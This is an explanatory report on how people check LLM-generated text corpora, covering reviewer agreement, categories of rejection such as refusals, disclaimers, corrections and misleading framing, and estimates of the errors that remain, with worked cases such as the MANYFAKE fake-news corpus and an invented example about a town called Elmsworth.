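# Human verification of LLM-generated text datasets: agreement between reviewers, reasons for rejection, and the errors that remain

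## How a generated corpus is checked: one example

A generated corpus is a collection of texts that a language model has written for training or testing other systems. It can contain news articles, exam questions, dialogues, product labels, or instructions paired with answers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write these texts much faster than anyone can read them, and some of the output is unusable because the model refuses the request, misinterprets it, or adds something that spoils the text. The people building the corpus therefore usually read part of it, remove what they can, and publish one or two figures on the quality of the rest. How informative those figures are depends on which texts the reviewers read, at what stage, and against what standard.

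Researchers generate data mainly because real-world data is expensive or unavailable to them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, cite its cost, its growing scarcity, privacy concerns, and the control that prompts give over style and rare cases. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested how much human data can be replaced when training models to check claims against evidence or answer questions about a text. Across eight datasets, they swapped human-made training examples for generated ones while keeping the total constant. Replacing up to 90% usually reduced performance only slightly. Models trained only on generated examples did worse on every dataset than models trained on the same amount of human data.

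According to Zhang and colleagues, most evaluations of generated data measure how well a model performs after training on the data, and don't examine the texts themselves. This method can't be used when the corpus is itself a test. A bad test item looks like a mistake by the system being tested, and usually a person has to read the item to discover that the item is at fault.

Checks on early generated corpora were modest. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to expand 175 handwritten tasks into 52,445 instructions with about 82,000 worked instances. One author judged a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance of each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had a correct output; 54% met all three criteria. The team released the data anyway, arguing that most of the faulty items were in the right format or partly correct and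 could still be useful for training. GPT-3 scored 33 points higher on unseen tasks after training on the data. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), published the same month, reported a similar check in which 113 of 200 random examples (56.5%) were correct. The other 87 included 9 incomprehensible instructions, 35 inputs that did not fit the task and 43 wrong outputs.

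*Self-Instruct* used a single reader, so we can't know whether a second would have reached the same verdicts. Many teams now use at least two reviewers and publish how often they agree. Some add an LLM judge, a language model that accepts, rejects or scores texts. For *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark of personalised language models, two annotators independently scored 30 behaviour histories and 100 queries, and an LLM judge scored the same items with the same rubrics. Other teams publish how many texts passed each stage, or an estimate of the remaining errors. These practices are far from universal. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They rated quality management as subpar in 30% of the works, and found that samples were often too small for a sound estimate of agreement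 or of the error rate.

### Agreement, correctness and the unread texts

A published quality figure may describe whether the reviewers agree with each other, whether their judgments are correct, or what the texts nobody read are like. Readers easily confuse these.

Agreement is the easiest to measure. Raw agreement is the share of items on which reviewers gave the same verdict. When nearly every text is fine, it can make reviewers look more reliable than they are, because two people who approve everything without reading will agree perfectly. Statisticians therefore also compute chance-corrected agreement, which is agreement beyond what a model of chance predicts. The usual measures, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, use different models of chance. When reviewers disagree, someone has to settle the verdict by discussion, a vote or a further reviewer, which is called adjudication.

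None of this establishes that the verdicts are correct. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) explains that agreement demonstrates reliability but not validity, since annotators can consistently apply an oversimplified or biased scheme. Two reviewers who share a wrong belief, or who both trust the same bad source, will agree on the wrong answer. The baseline accuracy figure for *SynthAVE* (2026), a set of generated labels for e-commerce products, automatically counts cases of agreement as correct. A separate check of those cases found a residual error of 2.37%.

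Agreement between reviewers can also be weak when most of the texts are good. For *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), two annotators rated the correctness of the answers in 110 generated question-and-answer pairs from 0 to 3. Their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47), yet 98.2% of the answers scored 2 or better, which counted as acceptable. This can happen because a split between a 2 and a 3 lowers kappa even though both scores are acceptable.

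Anything known about the unread texts is inferred from the texts that someone read. Klie and colleagues strongly recommend inspecting a subset of the *final* dataset and dividing the number of errors found by the number of items inspected to estimate the error rate. An error rate from an earlier draft applies to the final dataset only if nothing relevant changed in between.

### What MANYFAKE contains

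MANYFAKE is a corpus of 6,798 fake news articles that Wang, Koneru and colleagues built to test fake-news detectors (*Many Ways to Be Fake*, 2026). Its quality check bears on all three of this report's topics: agreement between reviewers, reasons for rejection, and the errors that remain. They argue that most stories in earlier test collections are largely or entirely false, while the more consequential articles mix a few falsehoods into otherwise accurate reporting. They wanted examples of both kinds, sorted by how each was made. Such examples are hard to collect from the web, where readers can seldom tell how a false story was produced.

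The MANYFAKE team started with 4,000 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already rated, half of them true and half false. It left out claims with vague ratings such as "mixture" and "unproven". It then generated articles using six strategies, which build on four that several of the same researchers had observed in an earlier study. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported on a university competition in which 110 participants used LLMs to write 252 fake stories. The MANYFAKE team kept three of the four strategies from that study and split the other, fact distortion, into the last three in the table.

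| Strategy | What the article should be |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | An invented story on a given topic |
| False statement expansion | A story that presents a false claim as true |
| Style imitation | A false story in the manner of an existing article |
| Minor misrepresentation | A report with small alterations to the facts |
| Fact mismatch | A true claim in a context that does not belong to it |
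| Contextual fabrication | A claim surrounded by invented circumstances |

Each strategy sets its own generation goal, which is what the model was asked to produce and therefore the standard against which a reviewer judges the text. A defect is any property that makes a text unfit for that goal, whether or not the text is factually false. In one example from the paper, the goal was to present a false claim as true. The article describes the Three Stooges, an American comedy act, performing at the halftime show of the first Super Bowl in 1967. They did not perform there, so the article is a good specimen. If the model had written that the trio never appeared, the article would have been defective even though it was accurate.

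Such defects matter because all 6,798 articles are labelled "fake", so a detector that correctly classifies an accurate article as real is marked wrong.

### What the reviewers flagged

Two trained researchers independently read 480 first-stage articles, 80 for each strategy. Their rubric defined the strategies, set out general principles of verification and gave criteria for each strategy. They could also consult outside fact-checking sources. The paper does not print the rubric, so an outsider cannot repeat the review or see how the reviewers distinguished subtle distortions from failed ones.

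The two researchers agreed on 93.5% of the texts. If both read the same 480, as the comparison implies, they agreed on 449 and differed on 31. The review produced 49 flagged texts in total, but Wang and colleagues do not explain how they settled the differences or whether one researcher's flag was enough for a text to count. Correcting the agreement rate for chance would require a breakdown of each researcher's flags.

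| Kind of defect | Texts | Did the later filters target it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: the model declined the request instead of writing the text | 7 | Yes |
| Fictional disclaimer: the text included a statement that its content was invented | 7 | Yes |
| Correction: the text put right the falsehood it was supposed to present | 17 | Yes |
| Unverifiable claim: the available evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted the news | 18 | No |

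Some of these defects damage a test more than others. A refusal is not a news article, and a disclaimer reveals the answer to any text-based detector, but both are fairly easy to spot. Corrections, which made up just over a third of the flags, are harder to spot because they can be ordinary journalism, and nothing in the text may show that they are in the wrong collection. Unverifiable texts were slightly more common. A reviewer can search for an obscure local event, find nothing, and be unsure whether it was invented or just never reported online.

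The sample covered the six strategies evenly, but the paper gives only totals for the flags, so readers cannot tell whether the 17 corrections were spread across all six or clustered in one or two. Clustering would matter because the paper's main results compare detectors strategy by strategy.

### Where the 96% comes from

After the review, the team ran a strict keyword filter and then an LLM-assisted filter over the entire dataset to remove refusals, disclaimers and corrections. With those gone, Wang and colleagues report a "sampled data quality pass rate" of 96%. A pass rate is the share of checked texts that reviewers judged acceptable, and it means little unless one knows the stage and the sample. Here the paper gives neither numerator nor denominator. The counts from the review do supply a pair that fits. Striking the three filtered kinds from the sample leaves

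480 − (7 + 7 + 17) = 480 − 31 = 449 texts.

Of those, 18 are the unverifiable ones, so 431 drew no flag, and

431 / 449 = 96.0%.

The published figure therefore matches a recount of the same 480 texts with three kinds of defect removed. The arithmetic suggests such a recount but does not prove it, since a rounded 96% would also fit other samples, such as 461 passes out of a new 480. But the paper does not describe a new sample, and "sampled data" most naturally means the data already sampled. The number 449 is also the number of texts on which the researchers agreed. This looks like a coincidence, and the two groups need not contain the same articles.

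If the recount is right, the same counts are enough to calculate every basic measure of a filtering process. The values below assume that the filters removed all 31 targeted texts from the sample and no others.

| Measure | Definition | In the MANYFAKE sample |
|---|---|---|
| Raw defect rate | Share of defective texts before any filtering | 49 / 480 = 10.2% |
| Filter recall | Share of defective texts that the filter removes | 31 / 49 = 63.3% |
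| Yield | Share of generated texts that survive filtering | 449 / 480 = 93.5% |
| Residual error rate | Share of defective texts after filtering | 18 / 449 = 4.0% |
| Pass rate before filtering | Share of checked texts judged acceptable | 431 / 480 = 89.8% |
| Pass rate after filtering | The same share among the survivors | 431 / 449 = 96.0% |

The 96% figure depends heavily on this assumption. If the figure is a recount, the filters get full credit for 31 catches because the researchers had already identified those texts by hand, and the result would be the same however well or badly the filters did on the thousands of articles nobody had read. A keyword list drawn up after seeing seven refusals may miss a refusal in unfamiliar wording. A correction may contain no telltale word at all, so only the LLM-assisted filter could catch it, and that filter can also throw out good articles. To measure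 these errors, someone would have had to draw new texts after the filtering and read them.

It is also debatable whether the 18 unverifiable texts are defects. Wang and colleagues define fake news by how it was generated, so an article belongs in the corpus if a strategy aimed at fabrication or distortion produced it. By that definition, a story about an untraceable event counts as fake, and the filtered sample would have a pass rate of 100%. Someone testing a detector, however, needs to know whether "fake" is the right label for the text itself, and the reviewers had no evidence that it was for these 18. Judging the text itself seems better for a test, since the detector receives only the text. If the reconstruction above is correct, Wang and colleagues judged the text itself when they computed the pass rate but relied on the generation process when they decided what to remove. They acknowledge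 in their limitations section that some articles may contain only partial or subtle distortions and that a small subset may be hard to verify conclusively.

### The rewriting after the check

People reviewed the articles immediately after the first stage of generation, but MANYFAKE contains later versions. A second, smaller model revised the text by adding invented authorities, adding background detail, making the style more like a newspaper's, or inserting true statements. For 3,390 of the final articles, the model applied one of these operations one to three times in sequence. For the other 3,408, it wrote three variants and kept the one it rated most convincing. Fixed rules then removed leftover notes, metadata and disclaimers, and the team discarded articles until every strategy had the same mix of topics.

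The paper states that only suitable samples advanced to the refinement stages. Reviewers could have determined suitability for the 480 texts they read, but only the filters could have determined it for the rest. Even the articles that reviewers approved were still drafts when they read them.

Rewriting could have raised or lowered the error rate. The final clean-up removes disclaimers that the filters missed, but each operation that adds material also adds claims that no reviewer looked at. In the Three Stooges article, for example, the operation that invents authorities credited the story to a national archive of live entertainment. Another operation inserts true statements, which makes an article more accurate overall. If the article's only fault was one small alteration, the falsehood may become very hard to notice. The revising model was instructed not to correct false information, but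 17 of the 480 first drafts contained corrections that nobody had asked for, so the instruction may not have prevented every correction.

An automatic check measured each final version's word count, average sentence length, score on a standard readability scale, and the share of the text taken up by its most frequent word. Wang and colleagues found no notable outliers in sentence length, readability or repetition, and attributed the long tail in word count to the different revision routes. These measures would catch a garbled or looping text, but a true article and a false one on the same subject can score identically on all four.

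The 4.0% residual error rate would mean about 270 defective articles in the full corpus of 6,798, but only if the filters worked as well on unread texts as on the sample, the rewriting did not change the defect rate, and the 480 texts are representative. The paper does not explain how the team chose the 80 texts for each strategy. Sampling error alone would widen the 4.0% to a range of roughly 2.5% to 6%, and the published data give no way to limit how much the rewriting could have changed the rate.

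A team can avoid this gap by placing the human check last. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Korean-language test of whether models can apply knowledge they already have. A model wrote 1,964 candidate questions. An LLM judge assessed each against eleven criteria, and a weaker model had to get the question wrong, which screened out easy ones. Questions that failed could be revised once, and 623 passed. Human annotators examined 301 of these and approved 252 without changes. The generating model revised the other 49 using the annotators' reasons for rejecting them, and the annotators approved 35 of the revised versions. All 287 questions in the finished set therefore had human approval in their final wording, although only one annotator checked part of the set.

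Annotators read every text in KLEAR, so the remaining doubt is whether they judged the texts correctly. Only 14.6% of the generated candidates entered the dataset, partly because time and budget were limited and many candidates that passed the automatic stage never reached a person. At the same rates, a corpus the size of MANYFAKE would take about 46,500 generated candidates, and people would have to read more than 7,000 of them.

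## Reasons for rejecting a generated text

Reviewers who reject a text should record why, because the team needs the reason to decide whether to discard the text, repair it, relabel it, or keep it with a warning for later users. A stray line of formatting takes seconds to delete, but an article that makes the wrong claim may be useless even if it is well written.

Whether a feature is a defect depends on the purpose of the corpus. The questions in *MultiHoax* (2025) are meant to rest on false premises, so a second reviewer checked each one against the relevant Wikipedia page to confirm that it contained false information. Where it didn't, the team added some. By contrast, half of the 1,200 generated articles in *Can Large Language Models Detect Misinformation in Scientific News Reporting?* (Cao, Jamalipour Soofi and colleagues, 2024) were supposed to be reliable accounts of COVID-19 research,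 but the model sometimes cited an imaginary journal or quoted a scientist who did not exist. An invented quotation is a defect in a "true" class even when it fits the research, though it may be intended in a fake-news corpus.

The examples below come from an imaginary corpus about a town called Elmsworth. According to a council report, the town opened a cycle lane in May, and accidents fell by 10% over the following year, as they did across the county. The "true" articles must agree with the report, and the "fake" ones must claim that Elmsworth has banned bicycles.

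| Category | Definition | Invented example | Usual detection | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines or deflects instead of writing the text | "Residents should ask the council about cycling rules." | Keywords for stock phrases, an LLM judge for the rest | Discard and generate a replacement |
| Fictional disclaimer | The output includes a statement that its content is invented | "Note: this story is fictional." | Keywords, then an LLM judge | Cut the disclaimer, or discard the text |
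| Correction | The text puts right the falsehood it was supposed to present | "Despite rumours, Elmsworth has not banned bicycles." | LLM judge or human | Relabel as true after a check, or discard |
| Unverifiable claim | The evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the claim | "A baker on Mill Lane now cycles to work." | Human, with a search | Keep with a mark, or discard |
| Unintended factual error | The text gets a fact wrong that the goal required it to get right | "The lane opened in June." | LLM judge or human, with the source | Repair or discard |
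| Misleading framing or omission | Accurate statements lead to a false conclusion that the goal did not call for | "Accidents fell by 10% after the lane opened", with no mention of the county | Human | Restore the missing fact, or discard |
| Wrong label or strategy | The text is sound but belongs in another class | A story about an imaginary cycling festival, filed under bicycle bans | LLM judge or human | Relabel |
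| Ambiguity | Careful readers can understand the text in ways that lead to different verdicts | "Elmsworth has turned its back on the bicycle." | Two human readers | Clarify, keep with a mark, or discard |
| Leftover instructions or formatting | The text contains parts of the prompt, placeholders, markup or notes to the user | "INSERT QUOTE FROM MAYOR" | Pattern search | Repair |

Unverifiable and ambiguous texts are easy to mix up. The sentence about the baker is clear but unverifiable, because the council report doesn't mention her. The sentence about turning away from the bicycle is ambiguous, because it could describe a ban or a change in fashion, and no evidence about Elmsworth would show which one it means.

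Not every corpus needs all nine categories. *TADDLE* (2026), a system that detects deficient peer reviews written by LLMs, uses six defect types, reduced from an existing catalogue of 23. Its developers merged overlapping types, dropped those that rarely occur in LLM output, and left formal faults to rule-based tools.

### Refusals and leftovers

Many refusals contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which a keyword search can easily find, but others are less direct. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), human annotators identified 94 refusals among 200 model responses. A search for 31 listed phrases missed 41 of them, mostly because the refusals were indirectly worded. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) therefore treats explicit and implicit non-compliance as separate features. Its LLM judge matched the human reviewers' overall label for 95 of 100 responses.

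Written rules help with borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a polite deflection with no substance as a refusal, along with an on-topic answer that omits the requested specifics. It counts a warning followed by the requested content as compliance. These rules are based on the output's content, which is what someone building a corpus needs to know about, and not on its tone. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a middle category, "partial refusal", for output that complies but includes a disclaimer, ethical remarks or elements of refusal. This category is worth copying because a partial refusal, unlike a full one, can often be repaired.

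Leftover tags, code and placeholders can be harder to define than refusals. Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, searched 2,268 generated articles for both, once with lists of phrases and patterns and once with an LLM judge. The two methods agreed about refusals on 97% of the articles (a kappa of 0.89), but about leftovers on only 84% (a kappa of 0.24). The pattern search flagged leftovers in 47% of the articles from one model, Falcon, while the judge flagged them in 13%. Zugecova and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives in the pattern search. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because they asked the judge about elements "unusual for human-written news article", which leaves a lot to interpretation. A rubric that lists the forbidden items (tags, unfilled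 placeholders, remarks addressed to the user) should give more consistent results.

Discarding refusals also changes the composition of a corpus. Each of the six models in that study wrote 378 articles, but the phrase list flagged 65% of those from Gemma and none from GPT-4o. If the team had deleted the flagged texts, about 130 Gemma articles would have remained beside 378 from GPT-4o. Topics that trigger refusals would presumably also have become scarcer. A team that wants a balanced corpus has to generate replacements for the texts it removes.

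### Corrections and wrong labels

A generated text can also have the requested form but the opposite meaning. Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*, call this "task flipping". They were generating tweets to train a classifier that determines whether a post supports a false claim, opposes it, or does neither. They asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet supporting the claim that a bowl of boiled garlic cures COVID-19. Three of the tweets supported it, but the fourth said that garlic is not a cure and told readers to stick to science.

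The fourth tweet is a normal tweet with the wrong stance, which the team's classifier for removing refusals was not designed to catch. A system trained on it under the label "support" would learn the reverse of what the team intended. To notice the error, someone has to compare the tweet with the request.

Relabelling would work well here, because the garlic tweet is a good example of opposition and "oppose" was the smallest class in the team's human-annotated data, with 1,039 of 6,819 pairs. MANYFAKE has no class for accurate articles, so its team could not relabel the 17 corrections that its reviewers found. Even where a "true" class exists, a correction should not move there automatically, because an article may deny the falsehood but also invent a spokesperson.

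Corrections and refusals also need separate counts. Using an LLM judge, Zugecova and colleagues found that 266 of their articles disagreed with the false narrative they were supposed to promote. Once they excluded refusals, 20 remained. Counting all 266 would have greatly overestimated how often the models wrote a proper article that disagreed with the narrative.

Labels can be wrong in corpora unrelated to fake news. *ClaimDB* (2026) tests whether systems can check claims against large databases, and some of its generated claims are meant to be undecidable from the data. Of these, 5% were in the wrong category and would need a new label. More of them, 11%, would need rewording because they contained terms from the internal structure of the database, which gave systems under test an unintended hint.

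### Falsity and disclaimers as separate questions

A text that is false, as requested, can still be unusable if it includes a warning that it is false. Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) recorded these two properties separately in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*. They used four OpenAI models to generate 19,800 social media posts on 11 public health topics and related subjects, to see whether the tone of a request affected the output. Two authors independently fact-checked the posts, disagreed on fewer than 1%, and settled those by discussion. They also noted whether a sentence before or after the main text warned that the post was disinformation.

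A false post counted as a success with or without such a warning, and refusals and accurate posts counted as failures. With neutrally worded requests, success rates ranged from 67% for the oldest model to 99% for GPT-4. All four models are now old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. A corpus builder also could not have used them to work out how many posts were ready to use, because some successes carried warnings.

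The low rate of disagreement is partly due to the definition of disinformation. A post counted as disinformation if it contained at least one incorrect piece of information, so a reviewer could stop at the first clear falsehood. This definition suits a study of whether models will produce disinformation at all, but not a corpus in which each article should contain exactly one altered fact, because reviewers wouldn't record a second, accidental error.

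Some disclaimers were part of the deception. One generated post made false claims about vaccines and ended by telling readers that this was only an opinion and that they should consult healthcare professionals. Vinay and colleagues distinguish such passages from genuine warnings to the user. A search for the word "disclaimer" would flag both, but removing the one in this post would make it less like real misinformation.

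Deleting a text because it contains a genuine disclaimer loses an article that may otherwise be good, and skews the corpus towards topics and models that produce few warnings. Cutting only the disclaimer saves the article, but someone then has to check for other giveaways, because deleting a note at the end achieves little if the third paragraph still mentions "the fictional town of Elmsworth". Wang and colleagues did both in MANYFAKE, discarding first drafts with disclaimers but only trimming the rewritten versions. A repaired text should still count towards the raw defect rate, since the model did produce the defect.

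### Not verified and shown false

Failing to find support for a claim is a much weaker reason to reject it than finding evidence against it. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Renze had used LLMs to draft a book of 366 daily entries, each built around a memory from Renze's life. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day. The models did not receive Renze's memoirs, talks or other writing. An LLM auditor later compared the main scene of every entry with this material.

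| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The setting or person is real, but the scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records anchors the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The scene asserts something false about the author's life | 19 | 5.2% |

Of the 366 days, 12 were verified and 354 (96.7%) failed verification. The records contradicted only 5.2%. Most of the other scenes are probably invented, since the models had so little to work with, but some may describe real events that nobody recorded. Renze therefore calls the 96.7% a verification-failure rate and uses "fabricated" only for the contradicted scenes.

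Logicians call the two standards the closed-world and open-world assumptions. As Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Verification Fails*, a reviewer using the closed-world assumption accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while a reviewer using the open-world assumption rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. For the memoir, a reviewer would reject 354 days under the closed-world assumption and 19 under the open-world assumption.

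The appropriate standard depends on the purpose of the generated text. A book that presents its scenes as real memories needs the closed-world rule. If the same entries were used as examples of *false* memories, the 19 contradicted days would be confirmed examples, the 12 verified days would be defects, and the remaining 335 would be undecided. The 18 unverifiable articles in MANYFAKE are likewise undecided.

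Renze acknowledges a weakness in the audit, which is that an LLM assigned the verdicts on LLM output and Renze personally ruled on only four points. Two LLM raters from a different model family each reassessed a sample of 60 days. One agreed with the original on whether a scene was verified in 57 cases, and the other in 59. On the full set of four verdicts, agreement dropped to 63.3% and 81.7%. The high agreement on whether scenes were verified supports the overall picture, although all the models could share the same mistakes, and high agreement is easy to reach when almost nothing passes.

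Much of the disagreement was over whether an entry was "weak" or "unverified". One entry claimed that Renze had worked 80-hour weeks at the software company Evernote. The records confirm the job but not the hours. The original auditor chose "unverified" because nothing supported the figure, while both later raters chose "weak" because the employer was real. The rubric allowed either reading because it never defined what counted as a setting. Renze has since proposed that a scene be rated "weak" only if a specific, named and datable entity from the records appears inside it. A real employer or city used only as backdrop would not be enough. The published verdicts predate this rule.

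Reviewers also find it hard to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026) evaluated an encyclopedia written by an LLM, and rated 68.4% of the claims as true and 30.5% as unverifiable. When human experts reviewed samples of the LLM judge's verdicts, they disagreed with it most on this distinction. If a source lists three directors of a company and an article names a fourth, the source contradicts the article only if the list is complete. A rubric can settle such cases in advance, for example by treating a list as complete only when the source presents it as complete.

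### Errors, framing and ambiguity

Cao and colleagues found that some of their supposedly reliable articles contained fabrications consistent with the original research, while others contained fabrications that undermined the whole article. These invalid articles tended to share less wording with the source. In manual checks of two samples of 50 documents, 2% of articles were invalid when ROUGE-2, a standard measure of shared two-word sequences, was above 0.4, compared with 30% when it was 0.4 or lower. They then kept only the articles that scored above 0.4.

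This is a sensible use of a small manual review, but "invalid" here means that the overall account was wrong, so an article with an accurate summary could pass even if it included an imaginary scientist. That might be acceptable for training a system to recognise sound science reporting, but not for testing one that checks quotations. The rubric should therefore state which facts have to be right, not just ask whether the article is true.

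Misleading framing is harder to catch because each statement may pass a fact-check. Liu and colleagues produced misleading claims to test verification systems. A model took a true claim about a clinical trial, table or chart and set out the relevant facts and the inferences that connect them. It then corrupted one inference, for instance by extending a result to a wider group of patients, but left the facts unchanged. All eight commercial models tested missed more of these claims than of ordinary false ones. For charts, the loss in accuracy ranged from 4.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 26.7 for Gemini 3.0 Flash. An LLM judge that checks facts one at a time may therefore pass a misleading article, so a human should check the framing.

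Since a corrupted inference does not always yield a clearly false claim, one of the authors checked every candidate by hand:

| Source of the claims | Generated | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 242 | 203 | 83.9% |
| Scientific tables | 230 | 200 | 87.0% |
| Scientific charts | 213 | 180 | 84.5% |

The remaining 102 of the 685 candidates were rejected. Most were ambiguous because they drew broad conclusions or relied on outside assumptions that the source neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted. Some of these would count as unverifiable under the definitions in the first table. A smaller number were accidentally compatible with the evidence, usually because a claim intended as an overgeneralisation turned out to be true.

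Liu and colleagues argue that one annotator was enough because the question was a well-defined choice between clearly infeasible and not. This is doubtful for ambiguity, since the most direct way to discover that a sentence can be read in two ways is to have more than one person read it. The annotator also saw the corrupted inference alongside the finished claim, and someone who knows where the error is may find a claim clearer than someone who has only the claim and the evidence.

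Discarding ambiguous texts can raise agreement between reviewers but also change the makeup of the dataset. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test for detecting false claims in model output, removed samples that contained ambiguous claims, and agreement between human annotators rose from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922. But the ambiguous samples were longer, averaging 5.30 claims against 4.26 in the finished set, so removing them shifted the test towards shorter texts. Marking ambiguous items instead of removing them lets users report results with and without them.

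### A checklist built from observed errors

A reviewer can't learn from general categories what a mistake looks like in a particular corpus. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) made a more specific checklist for *When2Call*, which tests whether models correctly choose between using an external tool, asking the user for missing information, and saying that they cannot help. A model generated the test's new questions and answer options. The team wrote down every error they saw in early versions and turned these errors into the checklist. They inspected 50 samples of each type after every round of changes to the prompts.

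The final checklist has 20 entries, such as asking for information that the user has already provided, or mentioning a tool that the user should not know about. In the last round, only four entries applied to any sample:

| Error | Samples |
|---|---|
| A follow-up question asks the user to confirm values already given | 3 of 50 |
| A question refers to something never mentioned, as if it were known | 4 of 50 |
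| A question is partly answerable without a tool | 3 of 50 |
| A question uses vague terms instead of specific values | 2 of 50 |

Ross and colleagues report that 94% of the answers and 82% of the questions passed, but their own counts give pass rates of 98% for answers (3 faulty out of 150) and 91% for questions (9 faulty out of 100). The published percentages match the results for the worst type of answer (47 of 50) and the worst type of question (41 of 50), so the team may have added up the failure percentages for the different types instead of pooling the samples. Elsewhere the paper gives 92% for questions. Readers can check these rates only because the paper prints the count for every kind of error, which few papers do.

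The 16 checklist entries with no hits suggest that revising the prompts worked, at least for errors the team already knew about. However, the checklist can miss new kinds of error. For example, Ross and colleagues mention that an answer meant to say "unable to answer" sometimes also contains a follow-up question, but the checklist has no entry for this. An "other" category with a comment field would let reviewers record such cases, and the team could add an entry once the same comment recurred a few times.

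### When a text has several defects

A generated "fake" article about Elmsworth might read: "Note: this story is fictional. Despite rumours, the town has not banned bicycles, the mayor said at VENUE NAME." It contains a disclaimer, a correction and a leftover placeholder. If the reviewer records only the disclaimer as the reason for rejection, a colleague may delete the first sentence and return the article to the fake class, even though its claim about the bicycle ban is accurate.

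To prevent this, reviewers should look for defects that ruin the text before those that someone can easily cut. They can ask the following questions in order:

1. Does the output contain the kind of text requested? If not, it is a refusal, however polite or informative it may be.
2. Does the text make the claim, and use the strategy, that the goal requires? If not, it is a correction or has the wrong label.
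3. Is the meaning clear enough to judge? If not, the text is ambiguous.
4. Does the evidence support the label? If not, the reviewer chooses between a factual error, misleading framing and an unverifiable claim.
5. Is the text free of disclaimers and leftovers? If not, it needs a repair.

The first question answered "no" gives the main reason for rejection. For the Elmsworth article, that reason is the correction. If reviewers can still judge the later questions, they should also record any defects they find there. *TADDLE* allows each peer review to have any number of its six defect labels, and counts the review as deficient if it has at least one.

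Counting only the main reason for each rejection gives totals that add up to the number of rejected texts, while counting every defect shows how often each problem occurs. The four counts in MANYFAKE add up to 49, the number of flagged texts, so its reviewers apparently assigned one reason to each. The paper does not give an order of precedence for texts with more than one defect, and a different order could have moved some texts between the disclaimer and correction counts.

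A fixed order also matters when software tallies the verdicts. Renze published the rules for converting the audit's notes into categories. Any entry containing "contradicted" went into that category, whatever else it contained. The program then checked whether the remaining entries began with "verified", "unverified" or "weak", and reported any it could not classify instead of dropping them.

After a repair, the reviewer has to start again from the first question, because the new wording may have a new defect or still have the old one. Of the 49 questions revised for KLEAR, 14 still failed.

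## Checking a text for false and misleading statements

A reviewer can spot most refusals, disclaimers and leftover placeholders just by reading the text. To find falsehoods, the reviewer has to look things up, often many times for one article, and then decide what the findings mean for the text as a whole. A full review has six steps:

1. Read the generation goal, and note which statements must be true, which must be false, and which sources count as evidence.
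2. Split the text into claims that someone could check.
3. Search the permitted sources for each claim.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. Reread the whole text and ask what a reader would conclude from it.
6. Record the verdict on the text, the category of any defect, and the evidence.

Suppose the corpus about the imaginary town of Elmsworth needs an accurate report on the new cycle lane for its "true" class. Reviewers may use the council's reports and minutes, the local business register and the archive of the town's newspaper. The model writes this paragraph:

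> Elmsworth opened a cycle lane on its High Street in May. Shopkeepers had warned the council that the lane would cost them customers. In June, Harper's hardware shop closed after 40 years on the street. Two more High Street shops had closed by Christmas. The council has since postponed its decision on a second lane.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lane opened on the High Street in May | Council report | Supported |
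| Shopkeepers warned the council about losing customers | Minutes of the March meeting | Supported |
| Harper's closed in June after 40 years | Business register, which gives both dates | Supported |
| Two more High Street shops closed by Christmas | Business register | Supported |
| The council postponed its decision on a second lane | Minutes of the January meeting | Supported |

Every claim passes, but most readers would draw two conclusions that the same sources undermine: that the lane drove three shops out of business and that the council is having second thoughts. The newspaper reported in February, before the lane opened, that the owner of Harper's was about to retire. The register lists seven shops that opened on the High Street between May and Christmas. According to the minutes, the council postponed the second lane because a grant was late.

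The reviewer therefore rejects the paragraph for misleading framing or omission, and records the missing facts and their sources. A colleague could repair the text by adding those facts.

### What counts as one claim

The reviewer treated the closing of Harper's as one claim, but either the month or the 40 years could be wrong on its own. How finely a text is split changes the counts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), an automatic system for checking long answers, defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with whatever details, such as time and place, are needed to identify it. The definition excludes advice, opinions and fiction.

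Song and colleagues compared their method with SAFE, an earlier system that split one description of a museum into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one mistake would count as three. Three raters preferred SAFE's lists in only 26 of 360 judgments, but the instructions asked them to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which Song and colleagues had designed their method to produce.

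Splitting a text into separate statements can also remove context that a reviewer needs. A reviewer can't check "His notable film credits include The Game" without knowing whom it describes. Other statements can't be split. Song and colleagues give the example that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. This statement links an event to later practice, so checking only that the event happened does little to verify the claim.

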